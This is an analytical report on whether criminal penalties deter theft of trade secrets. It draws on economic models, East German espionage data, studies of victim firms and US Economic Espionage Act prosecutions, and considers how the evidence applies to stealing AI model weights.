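# Deterring the theft of trade secrets and proprietary technology: the evidence, and how far it applies to AI model weights

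## Trade secrets, theft and the logic of deterrence

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Manufacturing processes, chip designs, chemical formulas and source code can qualify. Unlike a patent, which gives its holder exclusive rights for a fixed term in return for publishing the invention, a trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret, and one leak can end it. Since the 1990s governments have tried to discourage trade secret theft, especially when it serves a foreign state, with criminal penalties, indictments, long prison terms, public accusations, sanctions and a pledge between two presidents.

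Advanced AI models are a new target for theft. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The effect of threatened punishment on older kinds of theft offers some evidence of whether such threats could deter a state from stealing weights, but that evidence is easy to misread.

### What counts as a secret

US federal law defines a trade secret in the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996, which made trade-secret theft a federal crime and created a separate offence, economic espionage, for theft on behalf of a foreign government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must derive independent economic value from being neither generally known to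 others who could profit from it nor readily discoverable by them through proper means. The original text referred to what "the public" knew, but in 2016 Congress changed this to people who could obtain economic value from the information. A technique that every engineer in an industry knows is therefore not a trade secret just because the public has never heard of it.

The "reasonable" measures required to protect a trade secret can be fairly basic. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, in which the company had a fence around the factory, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find those measures sufficient, even though employees and suppliers had to know the machines in order to work on them.

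Model weights now have a statutory definition too. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Large models have billions of them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, describes them as months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars of computing in a compact, executable form that a competitor could reuse at negligible marginal cost. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), make the more limited claim that in some cases, but not all, the weights would let a thief use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost.

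That is the kind of economic value the statute requires, and it depends on secrecy. Trade-secret lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* conclude that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the criteria, as compiled software has for years. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), says only that they "potentially" do. The two views are compatible because weights can qualify only if their owner keeps them secret. OpenAI has published the weights of its open model but kept those of its other ChatGPT models secret. Other intellectual property rights fit weights less well. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) doubts that copyright covers them, since they are determined by a largely automated and partly random process rather than by human creativity. Trade-secret law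 does not require a human author or inventor.

A company could meet the legal test with precautions that would barely slow a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people have access to the weights because training a large model takes many teams. Its first line of defence is to limit access to those who need it, for as long as they need it.

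### Who decides to steal

A threat deters only someone who hears it, believes it and has something to lose. A theft is state-linked if a government, or people acting for it, carry it out, order it, pay for it or knowingly use it. Up to four parties may make decisions in such a theft.

Insiders are employees or contractors who already have access. They risk losing their jobs and careers and going to prison, and they usually live within reach of the victim's police. Most theories of deterrence are about people like this. *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (2019) combines fear of consequences with measures that reduce the opportunity to misbehave, and examines how both affect employees' attitudes. A change in attitudes does not necessarily mean fewer thefts, but combining the two approaches makes sense because an employer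 controls the opportunity as well as part of the penalty.

The company that benefits may have recruited the insider, or simply accepted files without asking where they came from. The EEA covers organisations as well as individuals, and it applies even if the thief meant someone else to profit. A company can lose money, customers and access to a foreign market, but the threat of these losses deters it more if it does business in the country making the threat.

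A state hacking unit breaks into networks from its own territory. One example is APT41, which *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property* (2021) studies as a case of Chinese state-sponsored intrusion. Its members probably gain little from the stolen technology itself. They gain pay, standing and a completed assignment, and they can be imprisoned abroad only if they travel or their government hands them over.

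The political leadership sets the unit's priorities and can tolerate theft or order it stopped. Theft brings the leadership strategic gains but risks diplomatic and economic losses, such as tariffs, sanctions, a disrupted summit or retaliation in kind. Presidents negotiate at this level, as when the White House announced talks with China on forced technology transfer, cyber intrusions and cyber theft.

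One operation can involve all four, and a penalty that ruins the insider may barely affect the others' decisions. If a ministry can find another engineer to recruit, a conviction removes one thief without reducing the demand for theft.

### When an attempt pays

Gary Becker's economic analysis of crime, from 1968, treats an offender as someone who weighs benefits against costs. Applied to theft of a secret, the reasoning comes down to one inequality. An attempt pays if

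*qG* > *c* + *pS*

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *G* the gain if it does. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the attempt, *p* the probability that someone identifies and punishes the thief, and *S* the thief's loss from that punishment. Each of the four decision-makers has their own values for these terms and acts on estimates of them, which may be wrong.

In the inequality, the expected punishment *pS* does not depend on whether the theft succeeds. This fits US law, where an attempt carries the same penalties as a completed theft. The thief also keeps *G* even after punishment, which is often realistic for knowledge because a court can order a rival to delete a file but cannot make its engineers forget what they read.

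Rearranging the terms gives the smallest punishment that deters: *S* must be at least (*qG* − *c*)/*p*. In an invented example, a secret is worth $10 million to the thief, an attempt costs $500,000 and succeeds half the time, and the thief has a 5% chance of punishment. The expected gain is $5 million, or $4.5 million after the cost of the attempt, so the punishment must be equivalent to a loss of at least $90 million. It isn't obvious that any prison term for an individual amounts to that, and a fine of that size would bankrupt many companies. Doubling the chance of punishment to 10% halves the figure to $45 million. Better security that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10% lowers it to $10 million, even if the chance of punishment stays at 5%.

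Deterrence by punishment raises the right-hand side of the inequality by making punishment more certain (*p*) or more severe (*S*). Attribution, or identifying the thief, affects *p* because nobody can punish an unknown thief. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt less likely to succeed (lower *q*) or more expensive (higher *c*). If *qG* falls below *c*, no threat of punishment is necessary. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, logging every access to a file both obstructs the thief and identifies him.

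People seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, although the two are interchangeable in the inequality, where doubling either one doubles the product. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economics research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. They called the evidence for deterrence mixed, whereas Durlauf and Nagin saw "overwhelming evidence" of substantial effects, but both pairs agree that severity is a weak deterrent. Tyler (2024) also considers the speed of punishment and ranks it between certainty and severity.

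The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the National Institute of Justice drew its points from an essay by Nagin, and Tyler relies on both Nagin and Chalfin and McCrary. More important for trade secrets, much of this research concerns police and ordinary crime, where detection can lead to an arrest. In *Deterrence*, Nagin refines the principle by attributing the deterrent effect to the certainty of *apprehension*. A government can identify a hacker abroad with great confidence and still have no prospect of apprehending him.

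The value of *p* is a matter of guesswork, though other hidden offences give some idea of how low it may be. *Wealth or Stealth?* (2025) cites an average detection rate of 15% for insider trading. At that rate, a thief who always succeeded and spent nothing on the attempt would have to face a punishment worth nearly seven times the gain to be deterred; at 5%, it would have to be worth twenty times the gain. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), drawing on Durlauf and Nagin's work, reports that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so where they think detection very unlikely, a small rise in the perceived risk can change their behaviour considerably.

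The probability of detection can also rise with the amount copied, as it does in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), which models a rival company that trains its own model on another company's outputs. Under the paper's assumptions, a finite penalty is enough to stop the copying altogether. This is a theorem about an idealised company that can be fined, so it is of little use for predicting how a government ministry would respond.

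### Thefts that nobody sees

If any of these levers has worked, the effect should show in the number of thefts, but nobody observes that number. Governments and researchers have only recorded cases, which equal the number of thefts multiplied by the share that victims or police detect and report.

Suppose that thieves steal 100 secrets in a year and 5% of the thefts are detected, which gives 5 recorded cases. The government then hires more investigators and announces tougher enforcement. Thefts fall to 70 and the detection rate rises to 10%, which gives 7 recorded cases. Theft has fallen by 30%, but recorded cases have risen by 40%. Recorded cases would also rise from 5 to 7 if enforcement had achieved nothing and theft had grown by 40%.

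| | Thefts | Rate of detection and reporting | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| After, if enforcement deterred | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| After, if theft grew and detection stood still | 140 | 5% | 7 |

When detection doubles, recorded cases fall only if thefts fall by more than half. Recorded cases can also fall when thefts do not. If thieves respond to a crackdown by covering their tracks, and the share of thefts detected drops from 5% to 3%, then 100 thefts produce 3 recorded cases instead of 5 and the policy appears to work. This makes recorded cases a poor measure of deterrence, because the certainty of being caught, which has the best evidence as a deterrent, also affects the count most directly.

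Official figures are also poor measures of how much theft occurs. The FBI's director once spoke of nearly 1,000 open investigations into economic espionage and attempted theft of intellectual property, almost all leading back to China, but that number measures the FBI's caseload. Estimates of the cost of trade-secret theft to the US economy, which the study of APT41 also cites, run from $225 billion to $600 billion, a range so wide that it could hide a large rise or fall. Prosecutions have a similar limitation. In *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*, the law professor Margaret Lewis observes that we cannot infer from the make-up of prosecuted cases whether the same proportions hold among thefts that went unprosecuted or undetected. She concludes that outsiders know little about how effective the US response has been.

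Thefts that are detected but not reported are also missing from public records, and the reporting rules for AI models have a gap. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service's copying of a model would not by itself trigger a report. Reports that are filed are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and legislators are to receive only anonymised totals.

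### What would count as evidence

A convincing study of deterrence would need a comparison group of companies, industries or countries that faced similar thieves but were not covered by the new penalty. Without one, a fall in theft after a law or an indictment could reflect a recession or a change of government in the thief's country, or it could mean that firms there had caught up and had less left to steal. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for a comparison group. *Crime and punishment* (2007) describes how Isaac Ehrlich's models seemed to provide strong evidence that sanctions deter crime, but a panel later found such results sensitive to the model's specification, the years of data and the variable used to separate cause from effect.

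The study would also need a measure of theft that enforcement does not itself change. The number of prosecutions is unsuitable because it can rise with enforcement even if theft does not. A network of intrusion sensors that ran the same way before and after the change in enforcement would come closer, at least for hacking, provided hackers did not learn to avoid the sensors. It is hard to think of an equally good measure of theft by insiders. Confidential surveys would avoid companies' reluctance to report theft, but would miss thefts the companies never noticed.

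Finally, a test of deterrence has to check for displacement, which is the move of theft to other targets, methods or perpetrators. If intrusions into American firms fell by 30 a year while the same state recruited 20 more insiders and broke into 10 more firms in Europe, American intrusion data would suggest that deterrence had worked, even though the total number of thefts was unchanged.

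## What stolen technology has been worth, from the Cold War to 2025

How heavy a punishment a government needs to threaten depends partly on what the thief stands to gain (*G* in the inequality above), so even a perfect count of thefts would not be enough to set it. Thieves rarely keep accounts of their gains, but East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, came close to doing so.

### East Germany's return on spying

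The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch kept a database, called SIRA, of the material its informants in the West sent home. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) uses its scientific and technical records, which cover 189,725 items sent by 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives a date, a source and some keywords. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while the most prolific, code-named Froebel and working at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344. The material went to state enterprises and research institutes, some of which had ordered it. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several informants delivered parts of the technology.

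The two economists sorted the items into 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the flow of items with each sector's total factor productivity, meaning how much it produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap between West and East German productivity should have narrowed more in sectors that had just received a lot of material. In simplified form, they estimated

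change in the gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (items received in the past three years ÷ sector output) + other factors

The other factors include the difference in patenting between the two countries, the initial gap, and separate constants for each sector and each period. The constants account for lasting differences between sectors and for shocks that affected every sector at once. The estimate of *ρ* was −0.049, so one more item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5%. An increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items per million euros) narrowed it by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. In the journal version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), the figure is 7.3 points.

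The spies were not spread randomly across sectors, which could bias the estimate in either direction. When West German firms invent more, the productivity gap with East Germany widens and there is more to steal, which would hide some of the benefit of stealing. If East Berlin sent spies where it expected to catch up anyway, the benefit would look too large. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only variation in spying that the Stasi probably did not plan. One version used where informants already active in 1970 were placed, and another used the loss of productive informants, for instance when they retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences were not statistically significant. They also checked West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other developed countries, with which East Germany did not share what it stole,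 and found no clear relation to the flow of stolen information.

Glitz and Meyersson's work is unusually careful for a study of such a secretive activity. Their finding that espionage raised East German productivity seems fairly secure, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the journal version, they conclude that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. In 2017 they estimated that the productivity gap, which they put at 189%, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, equivalent to a fall of only about 2% on the later measure. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a BSE Focus summary of the working paper, puts the increase in the gap at 9.5%. Electronics, the Stasi's main target, gained far more than the average sector. In the 2017 version, its gap would have been 562% without the espionage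 instead of 416%.

ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a note by a US think tank on the working paper, estimates that the programme cost €11 million and produced a gain of €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. If those figures are right and the chance of punishment was 5%, the penalty would have had to be equivalent to about €116 billion to make the programme unprofitable, which is more than any court can impose on a state, let alone on an engineer.

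The gain came with some harm to East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, and Meyersson, in an article reposted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for leading the world. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme ultimately a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success based on the productivity figures. Both may be right, since a country can raise its output with stolen designs while losing the ability to produce its own. The main regression holds patenting constant, so it probably leaves out part of the harm to domestic research.

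East Germany was also unusual among countries that steal technology. A Western embargo kept it from buying much of what it stole, which made theft more valuable than it would be to a country that can import or license technology. It had capable engineers, and the gains were largest in sectors already close to West Germany's technological frontier. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union often failed to turn stolen designs into sustained progress. That difficulty may matter less for model weights, which can be run without modification.

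The records also show that after productive informants stopped delivering, the flow of information in their sectors fell over the following years, so the Stasi evidently could not just replace them. Removing a well-placed insider can therefore reduce theft even if it deters nobody. But Glitz and Meyersson write that West Germany exposed few of the industrial informants, and that the Stasi tried to shield those in danger from punishment by deactivating them or bringing them home.

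### What the victims lose

No equivalent of the Stasi's records exists for recent thefts from American firms, so researchers have measured harm instead. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, a working paper from December 2025, Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known attempts at theft from court filings, Justice Department announcements, news reports and cybersecurity firms. They attribute 129 to China. The information reached its intended recipient in 126 cases. They could find detailed financial accounts for 108 victims that were listed companies or belonged to one.

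Kao and Tadepalli compared each victim with other firms in the same narrowly defined industry in the same year, before and after the theft began. Victims had not been falling behind before the theft. Within five years, their revenue and research spending were 40–50% lower than those of the comparison firms, and the shortfall lasted up to a decade. Those figures describe the later years. Averaged over the whole period after the theft, revenue was about 24% lower, and the fall in research spending was not statistically significant.

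Firms did not decline when the theft failed. At Valspar, an American paint company, a technical director downloaded trade secrets before taking a job at a Japanese competitor's Shanghai office, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The results for firms like Valspar are good evidence that successful thefts reduced revenue, and that thieves weren't simply choosing firms that were about to decline. However, firms that catch their thieves may be better run than firms that don't, which weakens the comparison. The losses fell almost entirely on firms that had claimed above-median damages, and were largest in industries that spend little on research, where an established technology keeps its value for longer.

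The effects on whole industries are harder to believe. Ten years after a theft linked to China, US exports in the affected product categories were 60% lower than in neighbouring categories. Yet Kao and Tadepalli found no clear gain or loss among other firms in the victims' industries. For both findings to be right, the victims would have had to account for most of the exports. Perhaps they did, as over half were among the three largest listed firms in their industry. Kao and Tadepalli call the effects "surprisingly large".

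The researchers could not find a corresponding gain, which matters more for deterrence. Chinese exports in the affected categories fell at first, then recovered, with no net increase. They are less confident of this result because Chinese exports rose in categories where the theft had failed. They could identify a listed company as the suspect in only 27 cases, too few to measure what the recipients earned. Some of the information went to start-ups, universities or government agencies, whose benefit might never show up in exports.

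East Germany shows the opposite pattern, with a clear gain for the thief and no measurable effect on productivity growth in West German industry. Glitz and Meyersson attribute the lack of effect on West Germany to how little the two countries' industries competed for customers. The harm to victims can therefore overstate or understate what a state gains. Kao and Tadepalli's sample is also limited to thefts that somebody detected and made public, which they describe as "the tip of the iceberg". The victims in the sample may have lost more than most, or they may have been better at detecting theft.

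### Why share prices hardly move

Investors appear to react little to news of theft, although they should if it costs firms a quarter of their revenue. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) looked at 103 announcements from 1996 to 2020 in which a listed firm was the victim in a US federal criminal case. The paper estimated how each share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and subtracted this from its actual movement. Over periods of three to 21 days around the announcement, the average difference never exceeded 0.5% in either direction and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

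Some cases were worse than the average. Shares fell by 6–7% when a company was among the defendants, but there were only seven such cases. They fell by about 2.4% when the secret was in the top third by value. Whether a foreign party stood to benefit made no detectable difference. Searle and Vivian tested 15 characteristics of crimes and firms, so a few would probably look significant by chance. Among the cases they describe in detail, the largest fall was at AMSC, an American maker of wind-turbine technology whose shares lost 22% over five days in September 2011. The Chinese turbine company Sinovel, which accounted for three-quarters of AMSC's revenue, had paid an AMSC employee for the company's source code and stopped accepting AMSC's shipments. Much of the fall may reflect the loss of the customer rather than the theft of the code.

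They offer several reasons for the small average. Most victims were large firms, and investors may treat theft as a routine cost of business that share prices already reflect. Most thieves were insiders who took files in unremarkable ways. A thief who wants to profit from a secret has reason to keep it from everyone else, which preserves part of its value to the owner. In fast-moving industries, the secret may soon be obsolete.

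Timing probably matters at least as much. An announcement can come years after the theft, when the damage has already shown up in sales. Kao and Tadepalli found that victims' shares had fallen by 20–30% within two years of the start of the theft, usually before the public knew about it. The announcement brought a further drop of roughly 4%, though that estimate is imprecise. Searle and Vivian therefore measured the effect of the news, which includes the reassurance that someone has caught the thief.

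They suggest that the portrayal of trade-secret theft as a fundamental threat to the economy "may simply be rhetoric", and warn that further criminalisation could do more to restrict workers' mobility than to protect innovation. Their evidence cannot support the first claim by itself because, as they acknowledge, their method may miss long-term losses. But it does show that a typical prosecution has little immediate financial effect on the victim's shareholders.

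### National totals

Policy debates usually rely on much larger numbers. The best known is the estimate by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property that trade-secret theft costs the United States $180–540 billion a year. As Ciuriak and Ptashkina explain in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (2021), that range depends on a 2014 study that put such theft at 1–3% of GDP. The study inferred the scale of theft from a proxy rather than adding up known thefts. Ciuriak and Ptashkina conclude that the true value of cross-border theft is much smaller.

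The numbers also change as people repeat them. Searle, in a review for the British government, attributes the 1–3% to "industry estimates". Chivvis, in a law-firm article, *Striking the Balance in Trade Secret and Corporate Espionage Disputes*, cites the Commission for a cost of up to $600 billion from trade secrets alone, which is above the Commission's own range for trade secrets. Glitz and Meyersson quote an FBI figure of about $19 billion a year. The highest of these estimates is over 30 times the lowest.

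The top of the Commission's range, $540 billion a year, seems implausibly high. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) cites a Chamber of Commerce estimate that American firms' trade secrets are worth $5 trillion in total. At that rate, theft would destroy more than a tenth of their value every year. But the $5 trillion may be wrong too, and the USITC warns that such valuations are very difficult.

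A 2018 report by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama put the cost of cyber theft to the European Union at up to €60 billion in lost growth and 289,000 jobs. Ciuriak and Ptashkina say the report relies heavily on the East German study, and they calculate that the 2017 estimate amounts to an extra 0.3% of income a year for East Germany. That estimate is a poor basis for calculating what hackers cost modern Europe, because it describes a gain to an embargoed planned economy from informants rather than hackers, and Glitz and Meyersson found no matching loss in West Germany.

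Better totals would still help little in setting a penalty. They mix state-linked theft with ordinary disputes between domestic competitors, and Ciuriak and Ptashkina say secrets leak mainly when key staff move between companies. The totals also measure the victims' losses, whereas a thief responds to his own gain.

A penalty has to deter a particular attempt, and the value of what thieves take varies enormously. Searle and Vivian could estimate values for 87 cases, partly from the loss amounts that courts use in sentencing, and these ranged from $7,500 to $3.16 billion. The arithmetic mean was about $95 million, but the geometric mean, which very large values affect much less, was $2.7 million. A penalty based on the arithmetic mean would be far heavier than most of these thefts required and far too light for the most valuable ones. The East German gains also came mainly from a few high-quality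 items.

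## Criminal penalties in the United States, 1996 to 2013

Until 1996, stealing a trade secret was not in itself a federal crime in the United States. Owners could sue the thief, and prosecutors could sometimes bring fraud charges. The one federal law aimed directly at disclosing trade secrets covered only government employees and treated the offence as a misdemeanour. Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor, writes in *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Bloomberg Law, 2012) that government lawyers had declined to prosecute employees who tried to sell their companies' secrets to foreign governments, because the existing laws made such cases difficult.

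Concern about foreign spying grew after the Cold War. *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets* (Searle, 2012) mentions the fear that political and military spies would turn to industry, a series of incidents involving French businessmen, and alarm at Chinese and Japanese purchases of American assets. Congress held two major hearings in 1996, both with FBI director Louis Freeh as the lead witness (Oblon, *The Economic Espionage Act*). The bill originally applied only to theft for foreign governments, but the final Economic Espionage Act also covered theft for private gain (treatise chapter *§ 5.02 Background*). When President Clinton signed it, he wrote that it would protect the trade secrets of all businesses operating in the country, foreign and domestic (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996).

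### The two offences

Section 1832 of the federal criminal code sets out the general offence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a secret without permission, intended to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and meant to harm the owner or knew the theft would do so. The secret must also be linked to interstate or foreign commerce.

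Section 1831, economic espionage, requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation or agent acting for it. It does not require the harm or the link to commerce. The benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic, according to the Congressional Research Service. A foreign company counts only if it has a substantial connection to its government, such as ownership or control.

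Under either section, courts can convict people of attempting to steal something that was not a secret if they believed it was. This allows the FBI to run sting operations with fake documents. Both sections also apply abroad if the offender is American or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States, but other countries may refuse to extradite defendants. In 2001 prosecutors announced the first indictment for foreign economic espionage, over material from the Cleveland Clinic Foundation, and Japan later refused to extradite one of the accused.

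| Offence and offender | Maximum penalty in 1996 | Maximum from January 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets, individual | 10 years and $250,000 | Unchanged |
| Theft of trade secrets, organisation | $5 million | Unchanged |
| Economic espionage, individual | 15 years and $500,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Economic espionage, organisation | $10 million | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

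Fines can exceed the maximums in the table, because a general federal rule allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime if that is higher.

### The changes of 2012 and 2013

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, left for a Chicago start-up that wanted to build its own high-frequency trading system. According to the law firm Pillsbury, on his last day at Goldman he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code to a server in Germany and deleted the history on his computer. A jury convicted him under section 1832, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In 2012 a federal appeals court reversed the conviction. The statute then covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and the court held that this excluded software meant only to carry out trades.

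Congress closed the gap that December by extending section 1832 to any product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. The new wording probably also covers an AI model that a company runs for its customers but never sells. The gap had not affected the economic espionage offense, which has no commerce requirement.

In *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, the law professors Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016) doubt that Aleynikov's files were worth much. He took 32 megabytes from a system of about a gigabyte. Some of what he took was open-source code, and none of it contained Goldman's trading strategies. If Dreyfuss and Lobel are right, his sentence was much longer than his gain from the files would explain.

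In January 2013 Congress raised the maximum fines for economic espionage, but not those for ordinary theft. It tied an organisation's maximum fine to the value of the secret, which makes sense because those values vary widely. But suppose that courts always imposed the full fine of three times the value, so that *S* in the inequality above was 3*G*. If attempts cost nothing and always succeeded, theft would still be profitable unless the chance of punishment was at least one in three. If only half of attempts succeeded, the threshold would be one in six. The 15% detection rate for insider trading is below both thresholds, and a foreign state company may never pay a fine that an American court imposes.

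### What prison adds to a lawsuit

Searle analyses how a criminal penalty changes the incentives of thieves who could already be sued. Civil damages work somewhat like a price. If a company expects to pay $1 million in damages for a secret worth $3 million to it, it can take the secret, pay the damages and still profit. Thieves who have no money can ignore damages, but they can still go to prison. Civil law also tends to deal with harms the victim has noticed, whereas a criminal penalty is meant to deter thefts that might stay hidden as well.

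A rival can also learn a secret by reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to see how it works. In Searle's analysis, companies steal when reverse engineering costs more than the penalty for theft, so a heavier penalty pushes some of them to reverse engineer instead. This shift would be a form of displacement to a method that is usually legal. Searle considers it a benefit to society, but notes that the legal status of reverse engineering under the EEA is unclear.

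Searle's third effect is that owners of secrets can spend less on protecting them if the law deters thieves. She counts the saving as a gain in efficiency. Dreyfuss and Lobel, drawing on the legal scholar Aaron Burstein, see it as a danger to national security. They argue that companies have too little reason to protect their technology because they do not bear the full cost when a foreign military obtains it, and that knowing they can turn to the FBI gives them even less. Both arguments are theoretical, but both can be true. The threat of prison could deter an employee while weaker security made the same secret easier for a foreign intelligence service to steal.

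### The first prosecutions

Searle used court records to assemble 95 EEA cases from 1996 to 2008, with 147 defendants. Current or former employees and contractors made up 76% of the defendants, and outsiders 17%. She could not establish the relationship for the rest. Toren counted 124 prosecutions by September 2012 and found an insider in more than 90% of them. Both figures may be right, because Searle counted defendants and Toren counted cases, and a case against an insider can also include outside accomplices as defendants.

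Foreign nationals made up 22% of Searle's defendants. She counted defendants of unknown nationality as American, so the true share may be higher. Only one of the 32 foreign nationals was convicted of economic espionage.

The punishments were modest. About 69% of defendants were convicted on at least one count. Courts sent 37% to prison or house arrest, for 22 months on average. They fined 35 defendants an average of $74,000, but one fine was $2 million and the other 34 averaged roughly $17,000. They also ordered 32 defendants to pay restitution to the victims. The median amount was $193,043 and the mean about $1.5 million.

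On these figures, a defendant faced a 37% chance of 22 months' confinement, or roughly eight months on average. If prosecutors charged one thief in 20, the average for all thieves would be about 12 days, and doubling sentences would add only about 12 more. The one-in-20 rate is invented to illustrate how little longer sentences add when prosecutions are rare.

None of this shows how many people decided not to steal. Searle's data begin with the Act, so they include no earlier period to compare with, and they leave out cases that prosecutors did not think they could prove. She concludes that the Act's drafters were wrong to focus on outsiders and foreigners, but a skilled foreign operative is the kind of thief her data would miss. She acknowledges this possibility, and leaves open whether criminalising the theft of trade secrets was efficient.

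Toren explains in Bloomberg Law why the charges understate the role of foreign states. He found only nine prosecutions for economic espionage (section 1831), against about 115 for ordinary trade secret theft (section 1832). Economic espionage is harder to prove, and the sentencing guidelines gave prosecutors little reason to make the extra effort. The Justice Department's structure also discouraged the charge, because investigators who acknowledged a foreign government's involvement in an ordinary theft case might lose it to counterintelligence staff, and their future funding depended partly on the number of prosecutions.

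### Few cases and small fines

Toren argues that the EEA cannot have deterred much theft because the government used it so rarely. By his count, prosecutors brought about eight cases a year nationwide. More than half of the 94 federal prosecutors' offices had never brought one. The Northern California office had brought 24, three times as many as any other. The annual number of indictments barely changed between 2006 and 2011.

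He may well be right, although successful deterrence would also produce few cases. His better argument is that potential thieves do not expect to be prosecuted. Victims contribute to the problem because many would not report a theft. In a survey Searle cites, nearly half of respondents would not tell anyone outside the company. Reporting a theft could expose the secret in court and damage the firm's reputation, and it would give the government control of the case.

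Moore (2011) takes the criticism further in *United States V. Spy*, a bachelor's thesis that uses Becker's model. From the memoirs of industrial spies, she concludes that the people caught under the EEA were not trained spies and that professionals rarely get caught. She also argues that large corporations have too much to gain for the penalties to deter them. The memoirs are weak evidence, since spies who publish their stories are likely to be the successful ones. Survey data on thefts and losses were inconclusive.

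Moore's point about large gains is more persuasive. In a 2012 indictment, prosecutors alleged that a subsidiary of China's Pangang Group had paid more than $12 million to the company of Walter Liew, who had hired former DuPont employees who knew its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The standard maximum fine for an individual was then $500,000. A fine of twice the gain would have been much larger, but Searle's data suggest that courts rarely imposed fines close to that size.

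Moore nevertheless thinks the Act deters some theft from smaller companies, whose secrets are not worth the risk.

### Why engineers may respond differently

Even if professional spies ignore the EEA, it could reduce state-linked theft by deterring the insiders they need. Dreyfuss and Lobel expect academics to be fairly indifferent to civil lawsuits over trade secrets but "very concerned by the prospect of incarceration". This worries them because the Act's vague definitions could also deter legitimate research and job changes. Honest scientists who are unsure what the law forbids may give up useful collaborations, without the Act stopping determined thieves.

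Insiders often gain much less than the secret is worth to its buyer. One Intel engineer who pleaded guilty had taken microprocessor designs to advance his career at a rival, AMD. Dreyfuss and Lobel report that in about 70% of the cases where Toren could discover the purpose, the defendant wanted to start a company or use the secret personally. Losing a career and spending a year or two in prison could be enough to deter theft for such gains. The threat of prosecution may also deter a buyer that operates under the same law. When a Coca-Cola employee and two partners tried to sell the company's secrets to Pepsi for $1.5 million in 2006, Pepsi turned them in, though one case is not enough to tell whether fear of prosecution influenced its decision.

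Engineers differ from most of the people studied in research on the certainty and severity of punishment. Toren describes defendants who were usually well educated, often with doctorates, and senior enough to have access to valuable information. They have more to lose than most offenders, and they lose much of it when their employer finds out, well before any sentence. They also have time to think, as did one programmer who allegedly copied files over the six months before he gave notice. These differences should make engineers more responsive to a credible threat.

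A burglary victim usually notices the loss, but a company may not notice when an engineer copies files he is allowed to open and leaves the originals in place. If he thinks he has almost no chance of getting caught, a longer sentence will hardly affect his decision. Executives who commission a theft leave less evidence of their involvement, and their company may pay the fine. The severity of the punishment is also hard to predict. Under the sentencing guidelines, it depends largely on the value of the secret and the loss to its owner, and *The Economics of Trade Secrets* (Searle, 2010) found that different valuation methods can give very different figures for the same secret.

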